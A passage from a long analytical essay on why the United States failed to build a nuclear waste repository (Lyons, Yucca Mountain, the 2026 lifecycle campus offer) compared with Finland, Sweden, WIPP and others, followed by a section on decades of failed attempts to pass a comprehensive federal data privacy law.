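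These objections reached Congress in March 1971, when the AEC asked for $25 million for the whole project. Milton Shaw, who ran its reactor development division, argued that the agency now had to test at the site. Hambleton answered that it should do the essential research before moving in. The AEC believed it could solve any problems through engineering as they appeared, whereas the Survey wanted safety designed into the project from the start. Docking feared that once the government had paid for land and designs, nobody would be able to stop the project even if it turned out to be unsafe.

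Some of the opposition rested on a mistake. Joe Skubitz, a Kansas congressman and the project's loudest critic, wrongly believed that the AEC had planned to pour liquid high-level waste directly into the Hutchinson mine a decade earlier. False warnings like this give officials an easy excuse to dismiss sound ones. Walker faults the agency for treating its critics as a single bloc, even though Docking and Hambleton had begun with open minds.

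In August 1971, Congress reached a compromise that let the AEC lease land but not buy it, banned testing with radioactive materials unless the agency could fully retrieve them, and created an advisory council with at least three members from Kansas.

### The lost water

Otto Rueschhoff was president of the American Salt Corporation, which ran a working mine whose entrance was about 1,800 feet from that of the proposed repository. In May 1971 he warned Oak Ridge that water from the aquifer above his mine could pass through the mine towards the waste. Old oil and gas wells could also let fluids move between the salt and the aquifer. In July he told the Survey that his company had pumped about 170,000 gallons of water down a well near Lyons in 1965 to dissolve salt, and did not know where the water had gone.

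Salt had appealed mainly because it was dry, so this ruled out the site. Hambleton compared it to Swiss cheese. A later Survey report ranked Lyons the worst of seven areas in Kansas where the government might bury waste in salt. In 1972 the AEC shifted its emphasis to storing the waste above ground in large concrete and steel structures, though it said it would keep looking for suitable salt.

Walker finds that the AEC knew about the neighbouring mine and the wells but took no concerted action to study them until the salt company complained. Hambleton had raised the drill holes and the groundwater eleven months before Rueschhoff's letter. Nobody settled Hambleton's concerns about heat and radiation damage at Lyons, because the water problem ended the project first, so only part of his warning was confirmed. Walker is the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over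 the AEC's regulatory work, so he has no obvious reason to be hard on the AEC. He accepts that it cared about safety and that the early tests justified exploring the site.

The AEC followed the 1957 committee's advice to use salt but, in its hurry, neglected its advice to do more research. This meant disregarding a second set of warnings, these about the remedy itself. According to Walker, the publicity reduced confidence in the agency and made its search for a solution much harder.

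### The Act of 1982 and the choice of Yucca Mountain

With the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress tried to replace improvisation with a set procedure. The Department of Energy (DOE), which had taken over the AEC's waste, was to study several sites, seek a licence from the NRC and build a repository. The Act also provided for a second repository, so that no single region would take all the waste. Utilities paid a fee of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity into a Nuclear Waste Fund, and in return the DOE agreed to begin collecting their spent fuel by 31 January 1998.

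By 1987 the Department of Energy had narrowed the choice for the first repository to Hanford, a site in Texas and Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Studying all three was expensive, and each had local opponents. That year Congress amended the Nuclear Waste Policy Act to limit study to Yucca Mountain and end the search for a second repository site. Members from the other candidate states could easily support this, and Nevada had only four of the 535 members of Congress.

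Nevada had no nuclear power station, so its people would bear the risks of waste from electricity that others had used. Skubitz had made the same complaint for Kansas in 1970. Nevada argued, among other things, that water could move through the mountain's fractured rock and eventually carry radioactive material away. The Western Shoshone Nation also objected. When President George W. Bush approved the site in 2002, Nevada's governor vetoed it, as the Act allowed, and Congress overrode the veto. The department applied for a licence in 2008, ten years after it was supposed to start collecting fuel.

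The Obama administration then announced that it would halt the Yucca Mountain project, citing Nevada's opposition. Harry Reid of Nevada was the Senate majority leader at the time. Congress has appropriated no new money for the project since the 2010 fiscal year.

In 2013 a federal court ordered the NRC to continue reviewing the application with the money it had left. The NRC's staff found that the repository would meet all the applicable standards, but advised against authorising construction until the department had secured land and water rights and an addition to the environmental study was complete. The commission finished that addition in 2016. The best available evidence therefore suggests that the site could work, but this is the staff's judgement alone, because the hearings in which Nevada could challenge it have never finished.

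In January 2012 the Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future, which the Obama administration had appointed to find another approach, recommended choosing sites by consent. A year later the Department of Energy largely adopted its recommendations and planned to open a pilot surface storage site by 2021, but none has opened. The first Trump administration largely halted the consent process and asked Congress for money to revive Yucca Mountain in three successive budgets, but Congress refused each time.

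Private companies' plans for temporary storage have also stalled. The NRC licensed sites in Texas in 2021 and New Mexico in 2023, despite strong opposition from both states. An appeals court cancelled the Texas licence, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2025. Even so, the Congressional Research Service cites reports that neither developer plans to proceed over the states' objections.

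### Why the missed deadline had so little effect

The department missed the 1998 deadline, and the utilities sued. Courts found that it had broken its contracts and awarded the utilities damages, mainly for the cost of storing fuel that the government should have taken away.

The Treasury pays these damages from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation for judgments and settlements against the United States. Congress does not vote on each payment, and the money does not come out of the department's budget. In 2002 an appeals court also ruled that the department could not use the Nuclear Waste Fund to pay the damages, so taxpayers generally bear the cost. By the mid-2020s the payments had passed $10 billion, and the government expected to owe tens of billions more.

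The contract's deadline put no financial pressure on the department, because the cost of missing it fell on people who had no part in the decision. Under the cost-loss rule, a department that bears none of the loss has no financial reason to pay for a precaution. If the damages had come out of its own budget, the department would have had to cut its laboratories or other programmes each year that the fuel stayed where it was. The payments also covered much of the utilities' expense of waiting, which gave them less reason to press for a repository.

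Charging the damages to the department might not have been enough, however. The department could not open a repository without money from Congress, and Congress stopped providing it. Congress could refuse to fund Yucca Mountain without having to find money for the damages, which the Judgment Fund paid automatically. A stronger design would have made it vote each year on paying them.

The Nuclear Waste Fund holds more than $40 billion, but the Department of Energy can spend that money only when Congress appropriates it, and there is still no repository to spend it on. Utilities stopped paying into the fund in 2014, after a court found that the department could not justify the fee without a repository programme. The Office of Inspector General's *Department of Energy Nuclear Waste Fund’s Fiscal Year 2025 Financial Statement Audit* (2025) found that the fund's accounts were fairly presented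 and reported one significant deficiency, which concerned access to its computer systems.

American power stations held about 99,000 tonnes of spent fuel in May 2026, and they add about 2,200 tonnes a year. At that rate, they have produced about 62,000 tonnes, more than 60% of the total, since the 1998 deadline. Opening Yucca Mountain would not clear the backlog, because the 1982 Act limits the first repository to 70,000 tonnes until a second is in operation.

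### The offer to the states in 2026

On 28 January 2026 the Department of Energy invited states to host Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses. Each would combine work such as uranium enrichment, fuel manufacture, reprocessing and waste storage or disposal, possibly alongside new reactors and data centres. Private and state money would cover most of the cost. POWER Magazine's *Five States Emerge as Finalists for DOE’s Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses* (2026) counts 28 applications from 26 states. Five of those states signed non-binding memorandums in July, and West Virginia signed one in September. On 1 December the department announced that it was drafting host agreements with three states.

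| State | What it has proposed or emphasised | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Enrichment, reprocessing, temporary storage and a permanent repository in Tooele County | Drafting an agreement |
| Tennessee | A campus centred on Oak Ridge; the state has identified areas that may suit a repository | Drafting an agreement |
| Oklahoma | Fuel manufacture and recycling, with disposal in deep boreholes | Drafting an agreement; no location chosen |
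| Idaho | The expertise of Idaho National Laboratory | Still in talks under its July memorandum |
| Louisiana | Component manufacture, uranium conversion and enrichment | Not among the three |

Oklahoma's plan differs most from the traditional mine. Deep Isolation would drill boreholes with techniques from the oil and gas industry, line them with steel and lay sealed canisters in them horizontally, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma among 3 states chosen for nuclear lifecycle campus* (2026).

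Idaho's position has changed least since 1970. Boise State Public Radio's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026) reports that Governor Brad Little said in September that he would defend the aquifer. The same aquifer prompted the AEC's promise to Senator Church and is still an obstacle to burying spent fuel in the state.

The scheme tries to change the host's incentives. An example with invented numbers shows why that might work. Suppose a repository would bring 100 units of benefit, spread evenly over fifty states, and do its host 5 units of harm through risk, traffic and damage to its reputation. Each state gains 2 from the repository. The country gains 95 overall, but the host loses 3, so every state wants the repository somewhere else. The other forty-nine states gain 98 in total, so they could easily pay the host more than the 3 it loses.

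The host also has to believe it will be paid. If the others offer 10 and the host thinks the money will arrive with probability *p*, hosting is worth 10*p* − 3, and the host should accept only if *p* is above 30%. If they offer 4, *p* must be above 75%. So a government that missed its 1998 deadline has to offer more than a trusted one would.

Tulsa Today's *OK's Nuclear Energy Opportunity* (2026) cites the department's estimate that the campuses could attract up to $50 billion in investment and create nearly 25,000 jobs. The approach has had some political effect. Portuondo's *Why some Republicans want to bring nuclear waste home* (2026) describes Republicans competing for the projects after decades in which politicians avoided the subject. But the states may be competing for the factories and reactors more than for the waste. Environmental groups such as HEAL Utah say the campuses are really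 a way of sending the nation's waste to their state.

None of the drafts is final, and none could create a repository by itself. KPCW's *Utah named in top 3 states for nuclear campus* (2026) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright acknowledged in November that Congress would first have to approve a new disposal site. Yucca Mountain is still the only candidate site the law allows. In August Nevada's senators announced a bill to rule it out permanently, which would leave the country with none unless Congress named another.

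The House passed six nuclear bills in the second week of November, including one, passed by 397 votes to 2, that would ease the licensing of certain fuel recycling equipment. According to *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (Keith, 2026), the bills deal with fuel production, licensing and oversight, and none authorises a repository. In its January invitation, the department expected the first facilities to open around 2027. Its December announcement gave no timetable, according to KSL's *Utah moves 1 step closer to hosting nuclear energy campus*.

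### What a better forecast would have changed

The commissioners would probably not have chosen the Lyons mine if they had known in June 1970 what they knew a year later about the wells and the lost water. They could have learned much of this with about six months of work, and their staff had told them that the studies might go against the site. They hurried because they had made a promise to Idaho and needed to reassure a growing industry, and these pressures largely caused the error in their forecast.

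Better foresight would have made much less difference after 1982. Reactors discharge fuel at a steady rate, so anyone could calculate roughly how much would accumulate. A member of Congress in 1987 might have underestimated the damages that would result from the missed deadline. But utilities had been winning damages for years by the time of the three requests to revive Yucca Mountain, and Congress still refused them.

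After 1982, the failure was mainly one of incentives. If those in power had borne the whole loss, including the damages and the burden on later generations, they would have had a strong reason to finish Yucca Mountain or pay another state to accept a repository. Instead, Congress has left more than $40 billion in the fund and has appropriated nothing for a site since 2010.

The good safety record of dry casks explains why no crisis has compelled anyone to act, but it is less convincing as a reason to keep waiting. The casks need guards and maintenance for as long as they hold the fuel, and each year of delay passes more of that work to people who never used the electricity. Still, a few more decades in the casks may do little harm, and the annual loss from delay could be smaller than the political damage from forcing a repository on a state.

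A lack of means is a less convincing explanation for the missing repository. The United States did lack a way to secure a state's consent that would survive changes of government. But the engineering was much further along. Finland and Sweden have made progress on their repositories, and New Mexico has a working one for defence waste, so it is hard to argue that nobody knew how to build one.

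## Where nuclear waste repositories were approved or built

Finland set a timetable for burying its spent fuel in 1983, a year after the US Congress passed the Nuclear Waste Policy Act. In October 2026 the Finnish government licensed the world's first repository for spent fuel. Sweden is building one, and New Mexico has had a repository for defence waste since 1999. Germany, Britain and Japan are still looking for sites. Experts in all these countries made similar forecasts about the waste, so differences in foresight are unlikely to explain the different results.

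### Finland's timetable

In 1983 the Finnish government decided that the power companies should investigate and select a repository site by the end of 2000, with construction to start in 2010 and disposal in 2020. The Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 gave the council of any proposed host municipality a veto. Reactor owners had to dispose of their own waste and pay into a state fund to cover the cost.

One of Finland's two nuclear companies, Imatran Voima, had been sending fuel from its Loviisa plant to the Soviet Union and later Russia. In 1994 Parliament banned the export and import of nuclear waste, so Finland had to bury its own fuel. The next year Imatran Voima and the other company, Teollisuuden Voima (TVO), founded Posiva to build a joint repository.

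In May 1999 Posiva applied to build the repository at Olkiluoto, an island in the municipality of Eurajoki where TVO already ran a nuclear power station. The municipal council approved the plan by 20 votes to 7 in January 2000. On 21 December, ten days before the deadline set in 1983, the government issued a decision in principle, a formal finding that the project was in the overall interest of society. Parliament ratified the decision in May 2001 by 159 votes to 3, according to Posiva's *Selecting the Site*.

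The decision in principle allowed Posiva to dig an underground research facility, called Onkalo, and study the rock in detail. Posiva still needed separate licences to build and operate the repository. It received the construction licence in November 2015, began building in December 2016 and applied for the operating licence in December 2021. The regulator, the Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK), was due to give its opinion by the end of 2023 but did not do so until August 2026. During the review, STUK found uncertainties whose effect on long-term safety it still had to analyse (World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review*). A trial of sealing fuel into canisters, from August 2024 to January 2025, also showed that the process needed improvements (Tu.no's *Snart klar* (2026)).

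On 22 October 2026, the government granted Posiva the operating licence to bury up to 6,500 tonnes of fuel in about 3,300 canisters. The work should last until the 2120s. But Posiva cannot start until STUK carries out a final inspection, and it has given no date for the first burial, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Finland chose its site on time but has missed its 2020 target for disposal by at least six years.

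### How Eurajoki came to agree

In 1993 Eurajoki's council voted to keep a rule forbidding a repository in the municipality, but it removed the rule in December 1994. Kojo (2008), in *Compensation as Means for Local Acceptance*, uses the minutes of meetings between the municipality and the companies to trace the change. The new import ban had reduced the fear that foreign waste would follow. Councillors also heard that the repository might go to a neighbouring municipality, a few hundred metres from the power station, and that the neighbour would then collect the property tax. TVO had supplied about a third of Eurajoki's tax revenue in the late 1980s.

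In 1999 Posiva agreed to lease an old mansion from the municipality and lend it €6.9 million for a new home for the elderly. The rent would repay the loan. The council approved the deal on condition that Posiva propose Eurajoki as the only site.

The earlier example of a host state, which gains 2 units from a repository and suffers 5 of harm, helps to explain why such a modest deal was enough. Suppose the host is a town that already has the fuel in pools beside its power station, and that leaving it there would do 4 units of harm over time. The town ends up at −3 if it accepts the repository and −4 if it refuses, so it accepts. Refusing looks even worse if a neighbour would accept instead, because the town would then live beside the repository without receiving the tax.

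The municipality's consent looks less admirable in Kojo's account than its reputation suggests. Researchers could not read the minutes until a court ruling in 2006. The municipality drafted a request for higher property tax that cited the repository's added safety risk, but the companies persuaded it to delete that argument. Finnish municipalities also had no public money to commission their own studies, whereas Swedish ones could use the national waste fund for information work. The council could veto the repository, but it depended so heavily on one company that it may have found the veto hard to use.

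### Sweden's site competition

Early drilling in the 1980s by SKB, the Swedish utilities' waste company, provoked angry protests. By the end of that decade, SKB had concluded that Sweden had suitable rock almost everywhere. SKB told visiting British advisers that it had learned "you can't just turn up with a digger", according to nuclear-news' *UK’s Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) visit to Sweden’s radioactive waste* (2026).

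From 1992 SKB, Sweden's nuclear waste company, asked municipalities across the country whether they wanted to find out how a repository might affect them. Eight expressed interest, and SKB paid for detailed studies of their economies and geology. Voters in Storuman and Malå, two northern municipalities without nuclear plants, then rejected further work in referendums. The last two candidates, Östhammar and Oskarshamn, both had nuclear power stations. They jointly negotiated benefits for both municipalities, including the one SKB did not choose, so neither had to undercut the other.

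SKB chose Forsmark, in Östhammar, in 2009 and applied for permission in 2011. The Swedish government approved the repository on 27 January 2022, and a court granted the environmental permit in October 2024. Construction began above ground in January 2025. SKB expects ten years of work before disposal can start, and the repository will have room for about 12,000 tonnes of fuel in 6,000 canisters (SKB's *Construction begins on Swedish Spent Fuel Repository*). SKB needs the radiation regulator's approval before it can excavate the repository itself (ANS's *Sweden’s SKB awards early contract for repository construction*).

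### The dispute over copper canisters

Both countries plan to use a Swedish design called KBS-3. Workers seal the fuel in a canister with an iron core and a copper shell five centimetres thick. They surround the canister with bentonite, a clay that swells when wet, and bury it 400 to 500 metres down in bedrock. The design depends on copper corroding extremely slowly once the oxygen left in the tunnels has run out.

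Gunnar Hultquist and Peter Szakálos, corrosion scientists at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, challenged this assumption. Their experiments suggested that copper reacts even with pure, oxygen-free water, producing hydrogen. SKB disputes that this happens on a scale that matters, and other laboratories have struggled to reproduce the scientists' results. The critics also worry that sulphide in the groundwater could pit or crack the metal. Some experts fear leaks after only a hundred years, according to taz's *Endlagersuche in Skandinavien*.

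To last 100,000 years, a five-centimetre shell must lose no more than 0.0005 millimetres a year on average. To wear through evenly within a century, it would have to lose at least 0.5 millimetres a year, a thousand times as much. But a pit or crack could break through with much less loss of metal, so a low average rate does not settle the argument between the two sides.

In January 2018 Sweden's Land and Environmental Court advised the government not to approve the project unless SKB could show that the canisters would last, although the regulator had viewed it more favourably. SKB submitted further evidence, which the regulator accepted, and the government approved the project in 2022.

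No experiment can run for 100,000 years, so outsiders have little basis for declaring the question of long-term safety closed. But a leaking canister need not contaminate groundwater, because Finland requires several barriers so that the repository stays safe if one fails. *The decision in principle by the Government on 21 December 2000* (Finnish Government, 2001) records Posiva's assurance that it could retrieve the fuel. Posiva must also update its long-term safety case within ten years of receiving the licence. Unlike the plans for Lyons, these provisions give the regulator a chance to correct a mistake while burial continues, although retrieving many canisters would be slow and expensive.

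### The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

The United States has one working repository, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), about 655 metres underground in salt near Carlsbad, New Mexico. It takes transuranic waste, mostly tools, clothing and residues from weapons production that contain plutonium or other elements heavier than uranium. Carlsbad's potash mines were in decline, and its leaders invited the federal government to the area after the Lyons project failed.

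New Mexico had no veto, but it sued and bargained for years and won firm limits on the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP). A 1992 act of Congress barred spent fuel and high-level waste from WIPP, capped the volume at about 176,000 cubic metres and authorised paying the state $20 million a year for more than a decade. The state also regulates the hazardous chemicals in the waste, so the Department of Energy needs a state permit to operate the site. WIPP opened in March 1999.

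In February 2014 a waste drum from Los Alamos burst underground at WIPP. Workers at Los Alamos had packed nitrate waste with wheat-based cat litter instead of mineral litter, and the mixture heated up until the lid gave way. About twenty WIPP workers received small radiation doses, and a small amount of radioactive material escaped to the surface. The department accepted no more waste for disposal until January 2017. New Mexico imposed penalties under its permit powers, and the department settled by agreeing to fund about $74 million of roads and other projects in the state.

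Carlsbad continued to support the plant, but New Mexico still does not want to be the country's permanent location for nuclear waste. The permit the state renewed in 2023 requires the Department of Energy to report each year on its progress towards a repository in another state.

### Germany, Britain and Japan

Germany's experience resembles Nevada's. In 1977 the state government of Lower Saxony chose the salt dome at Gorleben for a repository without openly comparing it with other sites, and protests continued for decades. Parliament restarted the search in 2013, and a geological review excluded Gorleben in 2020. The law set a target of 2031 for choosing a site, but in 2022 the federal company in charge of the search said it did not expect to finish before 2046.

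Germany also had a bad precedent in the Asse salt mine, where operators buried about 125,000 drums of mostly low- and intermediate-level waste. The authorities ignored warnings about water that they received in 1979, nine years before operators found brine leaking in, according to HeadTopics' *Onkalo*, which cites a 2011 report by the International Panel on Fissile Materials. The public learned of the problem only in 2008.

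Britain's attempt to find a repository site with local consent failed in 2013. Two borough councils in Cumbria, including Copeland, home of the Sellafield nuclear complex, voted to continue the search, but Cumbria County Council voted against. The process stopped because the government had promised that both levels would have to agree. A new search began in 2018, and after Lincolnshire County Council withdrew in 2025, the search focused again on Cumbria.

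Japan began studying high-level waste in 1962. It now offers municipalities up to ¥2 billion for a first survey, which relies on published geological studies and takes about two years. SpentFUEL, a trade newsletter, lists surveys at Suttsu and Kamoenai in 2020, at Genkai in 2024, and, since May 2026, on Minamitorishima, a remote island with no permanent civilian residents. Even there, a member of the local assembly and a senator from Guam are leading opposition. The grant rewards municipalities for starting the process, but none has agreed to host a repository.

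### Which explanations hold up

| Site | Nuclear industry already there | Who could block it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto, Finland | Power station | Municipal council | Licensed; no fuel buried |
| Forsmark, Sweden | Power station | Municipal council, with some doubt about whether its veto would hold | Under construction |
| WIPP, New Mexico | None of importance | No formal veto; the state controls a permit | Open since 1999 |
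| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Weapons test site next door | The state, but Congress could override it | No money since 2010 |
| Gorleben, Germany | None before 1977 | No local veto | Excluded |
| Cumbria, Britain | Sellafield | Borough and county councils in 2013 | New search |

The availability of suitable rock explains little about where repositories were approved or built. Posiva, Finland's nuclear waste company, found all four of its final candidate sites suitable, and Sweden had far more good rock than it needed. Germany and the United States both have plenty of salt, which can also host a repository.

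Local nuclear employment helps repositories win approval, since Olkiluoto and Forsmark both had power stations. It was not enough in Cumbria, however, and WIPP succeeded without it. Cumbria's refusal came from the county, which had to answer to people far from Sellafield. Nevada was similarly divided over Yucca Mountain, where Nye County supported a repository that the state opposed. A town's consent therefore counts for little if a higher authority that can stop the project bears some of the risk and receives few of the benefits.

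Local consent may be close to necessary for a repository. None of the three sites that opened or won approval faced lasting opposition from its state or municipality, whereas the proposed sites in Nevada and at Gorleben did. But experience in Britain and Japan shows that consent is not sufficient.

Trust in the regulator is harder to test. In a presentation from Eurajoki, Jalonen (2014) attributes STUK's reputation to its independence, and the regulator's long review of Posiva's application supports this. But he also reports that property tax provides 27% of the municipality's income, so trust is difficult to separate from financial dependence. In a 2026 American poll commissioned by Deep Isolation, 68% of respondents trusted scientists and engineers to guide decisions on waste, and 37% trusted government acting alone to set nuclear policy. Deep Isolation sells a borehole disposal method,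 so its survey should be treated with some caution.

The clearest difference from the United States is that in Finland and Sweden, delay hurt the companies that could build a repository. In 1993 the Finnish Parliament rejected a new reactor, partly because the power companies had not solved the waste problem. The utility TVO wanted to apply again, so it needed a repository. Parliament approved one in 2001 and a new reactor a year later. A 1977 Swedish law had created a similar incentive by requiring utilities to show how they would dispose of the waste safely before they could fuel new reactors. California has barred new nuclear stations since 1976 until the federal government approves a method of disposal, but this puts pressure on utilities, which cannot build a repository themselves, and not on Congress and the Department of Energy, which could.

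Japan is a partial exception. Some of Kansai Electric's spent fuel storage could be full as early as the 2028 fiscal year, so delay is becoming a problem for the company, but it has not found a host. The people with the power to offer a site also need a strong reason to act.

### How much of the American failure the comparisons explain

The American deadline of 1998 was unrealistic. Finland took 43 years from its timetable to an operating licence, and WIPP took 25 from the first drilling near Carlsbad in 1974 to its opening. At those speeds, a programme that began with the Act of 1982 would have opened a repository between 2007 and 2025. Even a well-run programme would probably have missed the deadline and left the government owing utilities damages for a decade or more.

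The comparisons explain much better why the United States still has no site in prospect. Finland and Sweden obtained local consent and made delay costly to the companies that had to find a site, and New Mexico won enough control to accept WIPP. Yucca Mountain had none of these advantages. These are mainly differences in incentives. The mistake at Lyons was more a matter of haste, whereas TVO began investigating Olkiluoto in 1987, thirteen years before the Finnish government committed to the site.

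The evidence is thin, however. Finland and Sweden are hardly two independent successes, because they are neighbours that share a disposal method and much of their research. Finland's licence covers only about a fifteenth of the amount of spent fuel already stored at power stations across the United States. Most of the American communities that store this fuel want it moved to another state, and if every possible host could have vetoed a repository, the United States might have searched for as long as Japan has.

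## Data privacy: sixty years of warnings and no comprehensive federal law in the United States

American scholars and officials have warned since the mid-1960s that computers would let organisations assemble detailed records of people's lives. Congress responded with laws for particular kinds of record, such as credit reports, and for the files that federal agencies hold. It has never passed a comprehensive law that sets rules for personal data across the whole economy. Unlike a nuclear waste repository, such a law does not need a town willing to live beside it, and legislators in Europe and in nearly half the American states have written working examples.

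### The National Data Center

In 1965 a committee of social scientists led by Richard Ruggles, an economist at Yale, proposed that the government pool its agencies' statistical records. The Bureau of the Budget took up the idea as a National Data Center. Its supporters wanted better statistics and had no interest in files on individuals. Critics answered that linking a person's tax and employment records requires knowing whose records they are, so the center could also produce a dossier on anyone.

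Representative Cornelius Gallagher of New Jersey held hearings on the proposal in July 1966. Most of the alarm was about a single government computer. But Paul Baran, a RAND Corporation engineer whose ideas later helped shape the internet, warned the subcommittee that many separate computer systems could threaten privacy in the same way once communication lines connected them.

Gallagher's subcommittee advised in 1968 that the government should not build the national data centre until it could guarantee privacy, and the centre was never built. Congress therefore heeded the warning about the immediate danger.

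Two law professors broadened the argument. Alan Westin of Columbia, in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), defined privacy as people's claim to decide when, how and how much others learn about them. Arthur Miller of Michigan, in *The Assault on Privacy* (1971), described the files kept by credit bureaus and government, and thought the law controlled neither properly. Congress had given people the right to see and dispute their credit reports in 1970, but not most other records that companies kept about them.

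### The principles of 1973

In 1972 the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, Elliot Richardson, appointed a committee to study the spread of computerised records. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, chaired it. Its report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), set out five principles:

1. No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose very existence is secret.
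2. People must be able to find out what a record contains about them and how the organisation uses it.
3. People must be able to stop an organisation from using information it collected for one purpose for another purpose without their consent.
4. People must be able to correct or amend a record about themselves.
5. An organisation that keeps or uses personal records must make sure they are reliable for their intended use and take precautions against misuse.

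The committee wanted Congress to impose these rules on every automated system of personal data, whether a government or a company ran it. It recommended civil and criminal penalties and a right for individuals to sue for damages. American legislators still disagree about how far the rules should reach and who should enforce them.

### The Privacy Act and the advice of 1977

In May 1974 Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina introduced a bill that covered companies as well as governments. The version Congress passed that December, the Privacy Act, applied only to federal agencies. An agency must announce each system of records it keeps, let people see and correct their own records, and get their consent before disclosing them. A person can sue an agency for some violations.

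The Privacy Act of 1974 has a large exception for "routine use", which lets an agency share a record for a purpose compatible with the one it was collected for. Agencies soon interpreted this exception broadly. In 1977 the government began comparing welfare rolls with its own payroll to find employees who were claiming benefits improperly. Such a comparison combines two agencies' files without a central computer.

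Congress left the question of how to regulate companies to a new Privacy Protection Study Commission, which made more than 150 recommendations in 1977. The commission found that people had little control over records held by banks, insurers, doctors and employers. But it advised against extending the Privacy Act to companies, because their records and uses varied too much for one statute. It preferred separate rules for each industry, some of them voluntary. Congress adopted only a few of the recommendations, including limits on the government's access to bank records, which became law in 1978.

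The official body that studied the question most closely recommended against a general law. That advice complicates the view that Congress has simply ignored warnings since 1973, although Congress did not adopt most of what the body recommended instead.

### Attempts at a general law, 2000 to 2024

The web revived the question, and in May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, asked Congress for a law on online privacy. In an FTC survey, only 20% of a random sample of commercial websites that collected personal information had at least partly adopted all four practices the agency considered basic: telling visitors what the site collected, giving them a choice, letting them see their data and keeping the data secure. The commissioners approved the request by three votes to two. Timothy Muris, who became chairman in 2001, thought a new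 law was premature and preferred to enforce the existing ones.

President Barack Obama proposed a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights in February 2012 and published a draft bill three years later. Business groups found the bill too strict, privacy groups found it too weak, and Congress never took it up.

Congress came closest to passing a comprehensive privacy law in July 2022, when the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 53 to 2 to approve the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. The two opponents were California Democrats who feared that it would weaken their state's law. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, shared their objection, and the bill never reached the House floor. In 2024 the Republican chair of the House committee and the Democratic chair of its Senate counterpart drafted a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act. House Republican leaders opposed it, and the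 House committee cancelled its vote on the bill in June.

### The SECURE Data Act of 2026

In February 2025 Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the new committee chairman, set up a Republican working group to start again. The bill that John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced in April 2026 came out of that group, according to *SECURE Data Act* (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, 2026). The bill has no Senate companion and no Democratic support.

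The bill would let people see, correct and delete their data, and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. Companies would need consent before processing sensitive data, such as health records or precise location. Data brokers, which sell information about people who are not their customers, would have to register with the FTC. Under the main thresholds listed in National Law Review's *One Nation, One Privacy Law* (2026), the bill would cover a company that handles the data of more than 200,000 people a year and has revenue of at least $25 million, or one that handles the data of at least 100,000 and earns a quarter of its revenue from selling it.

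The bill's critics concentrate on data minimisation, the rule that a company should collect no more than it needs. The bill would limit collection to what is reasonably necessary for the purposes a company has disclosed. In testimony to the House, Fitzgerald (2026), deputy director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a company could therefore collect almost anything by listing enough purposes in a privacy policy. Cliff Bentz, an Oregon Republican, lent some support to her view when he told the June hearing that he scrolls past such policies and clicks "yes", according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

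People who skip privacy policies are behaving sensibly. *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) estimated that an American who read the policies of every website they visited would spend about 201 hours a year, or five full working weeks, reading them.

| Bill | Sponsors | Effect on state laws | Can individuals sue? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act, 2022 | Both parties | Overrides most, with listed exceptions | Yes, in limited cases and after a two-year delay | Committee approved it 53 to 2; no House vote |
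| American Privacy Rights Act, 2024 | Both parties | Overrides most, with listed exceptions | Yes, in limited cases | Committee cancelled its vote |
| SECURE Data Act, 2026 | Republicans only | Overrides any that relate to its provisions | No | Still in committee |

LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) listed the bill as pending in committee at the end of August, and no vote appears to have followed. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November. In *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, Bracy (2026) expects Frank Pallone of New Jersey, a sponsor of the earlier compromises, to lead the House committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic Senate majority at 56 to 44. Most bills need 60 votes there to end debate, so a privacy law would still need at least four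 Republican votes and President Trump's signature.

### Whether federal law should override state law

California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in 2018. By November 2026, 23 states had one, according to Jones (2026), *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*, a summary from a technology trade association. Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont joined that year. Other counts differ by one or two because lawyers disagree about which laws are broad enough to include. National Law Review's *Adding to the Count* (2026) counts 24, apparently including Florida's law, which applies to fewer companies.

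Business groups want a single federal law to replace the state privacy laws. The US Chamber of Commerce says it has called for a national framework for over a decade, and that varying state rules confuse consumers and raise costs. Most congressional Republicans agree, and add that people in states without such laws have no comprehensive protection.

Most Democrats, privacy groups and state regulators would accept a federal law that sets a minimum and lets states go further, which is how the federal rules on medical privacy work. Pallone told the June hearing that the 2026 bill would stop Maryland from banning the sale of sensitive data and end Californians' right to delete their data from every broker with one request. Eighteen state attorneys general also opposed the bill, as LaCasse reports in *US SECURE Data Act faces criticism during first hearing in Congress*.

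The state laws are more alike than the complaints about a patchwork suggest. Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, who wants a federal law, told the same hearing that 21 of the 22 state laws enacted by then shared a core structure, but she was concerned that amendments were making them diverge. ArentFox Schiff's *New State Privacy Laws Signal Growing Partisan Divide* (2026) reports the same trend, with Republican states widening exemptions to ease the burden on companies and Democratic states adding categories of sensitive data and new duties.

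Each new state law also changes what business groups and privacy groups would gain from a federal compromise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a compromise overriding most state laws but letting individuals sue in some cases is worth 4 to each side. Each side has enough allies in Congress to block the compromise, and will do so if having no federal law is worth more than 4 to that side.

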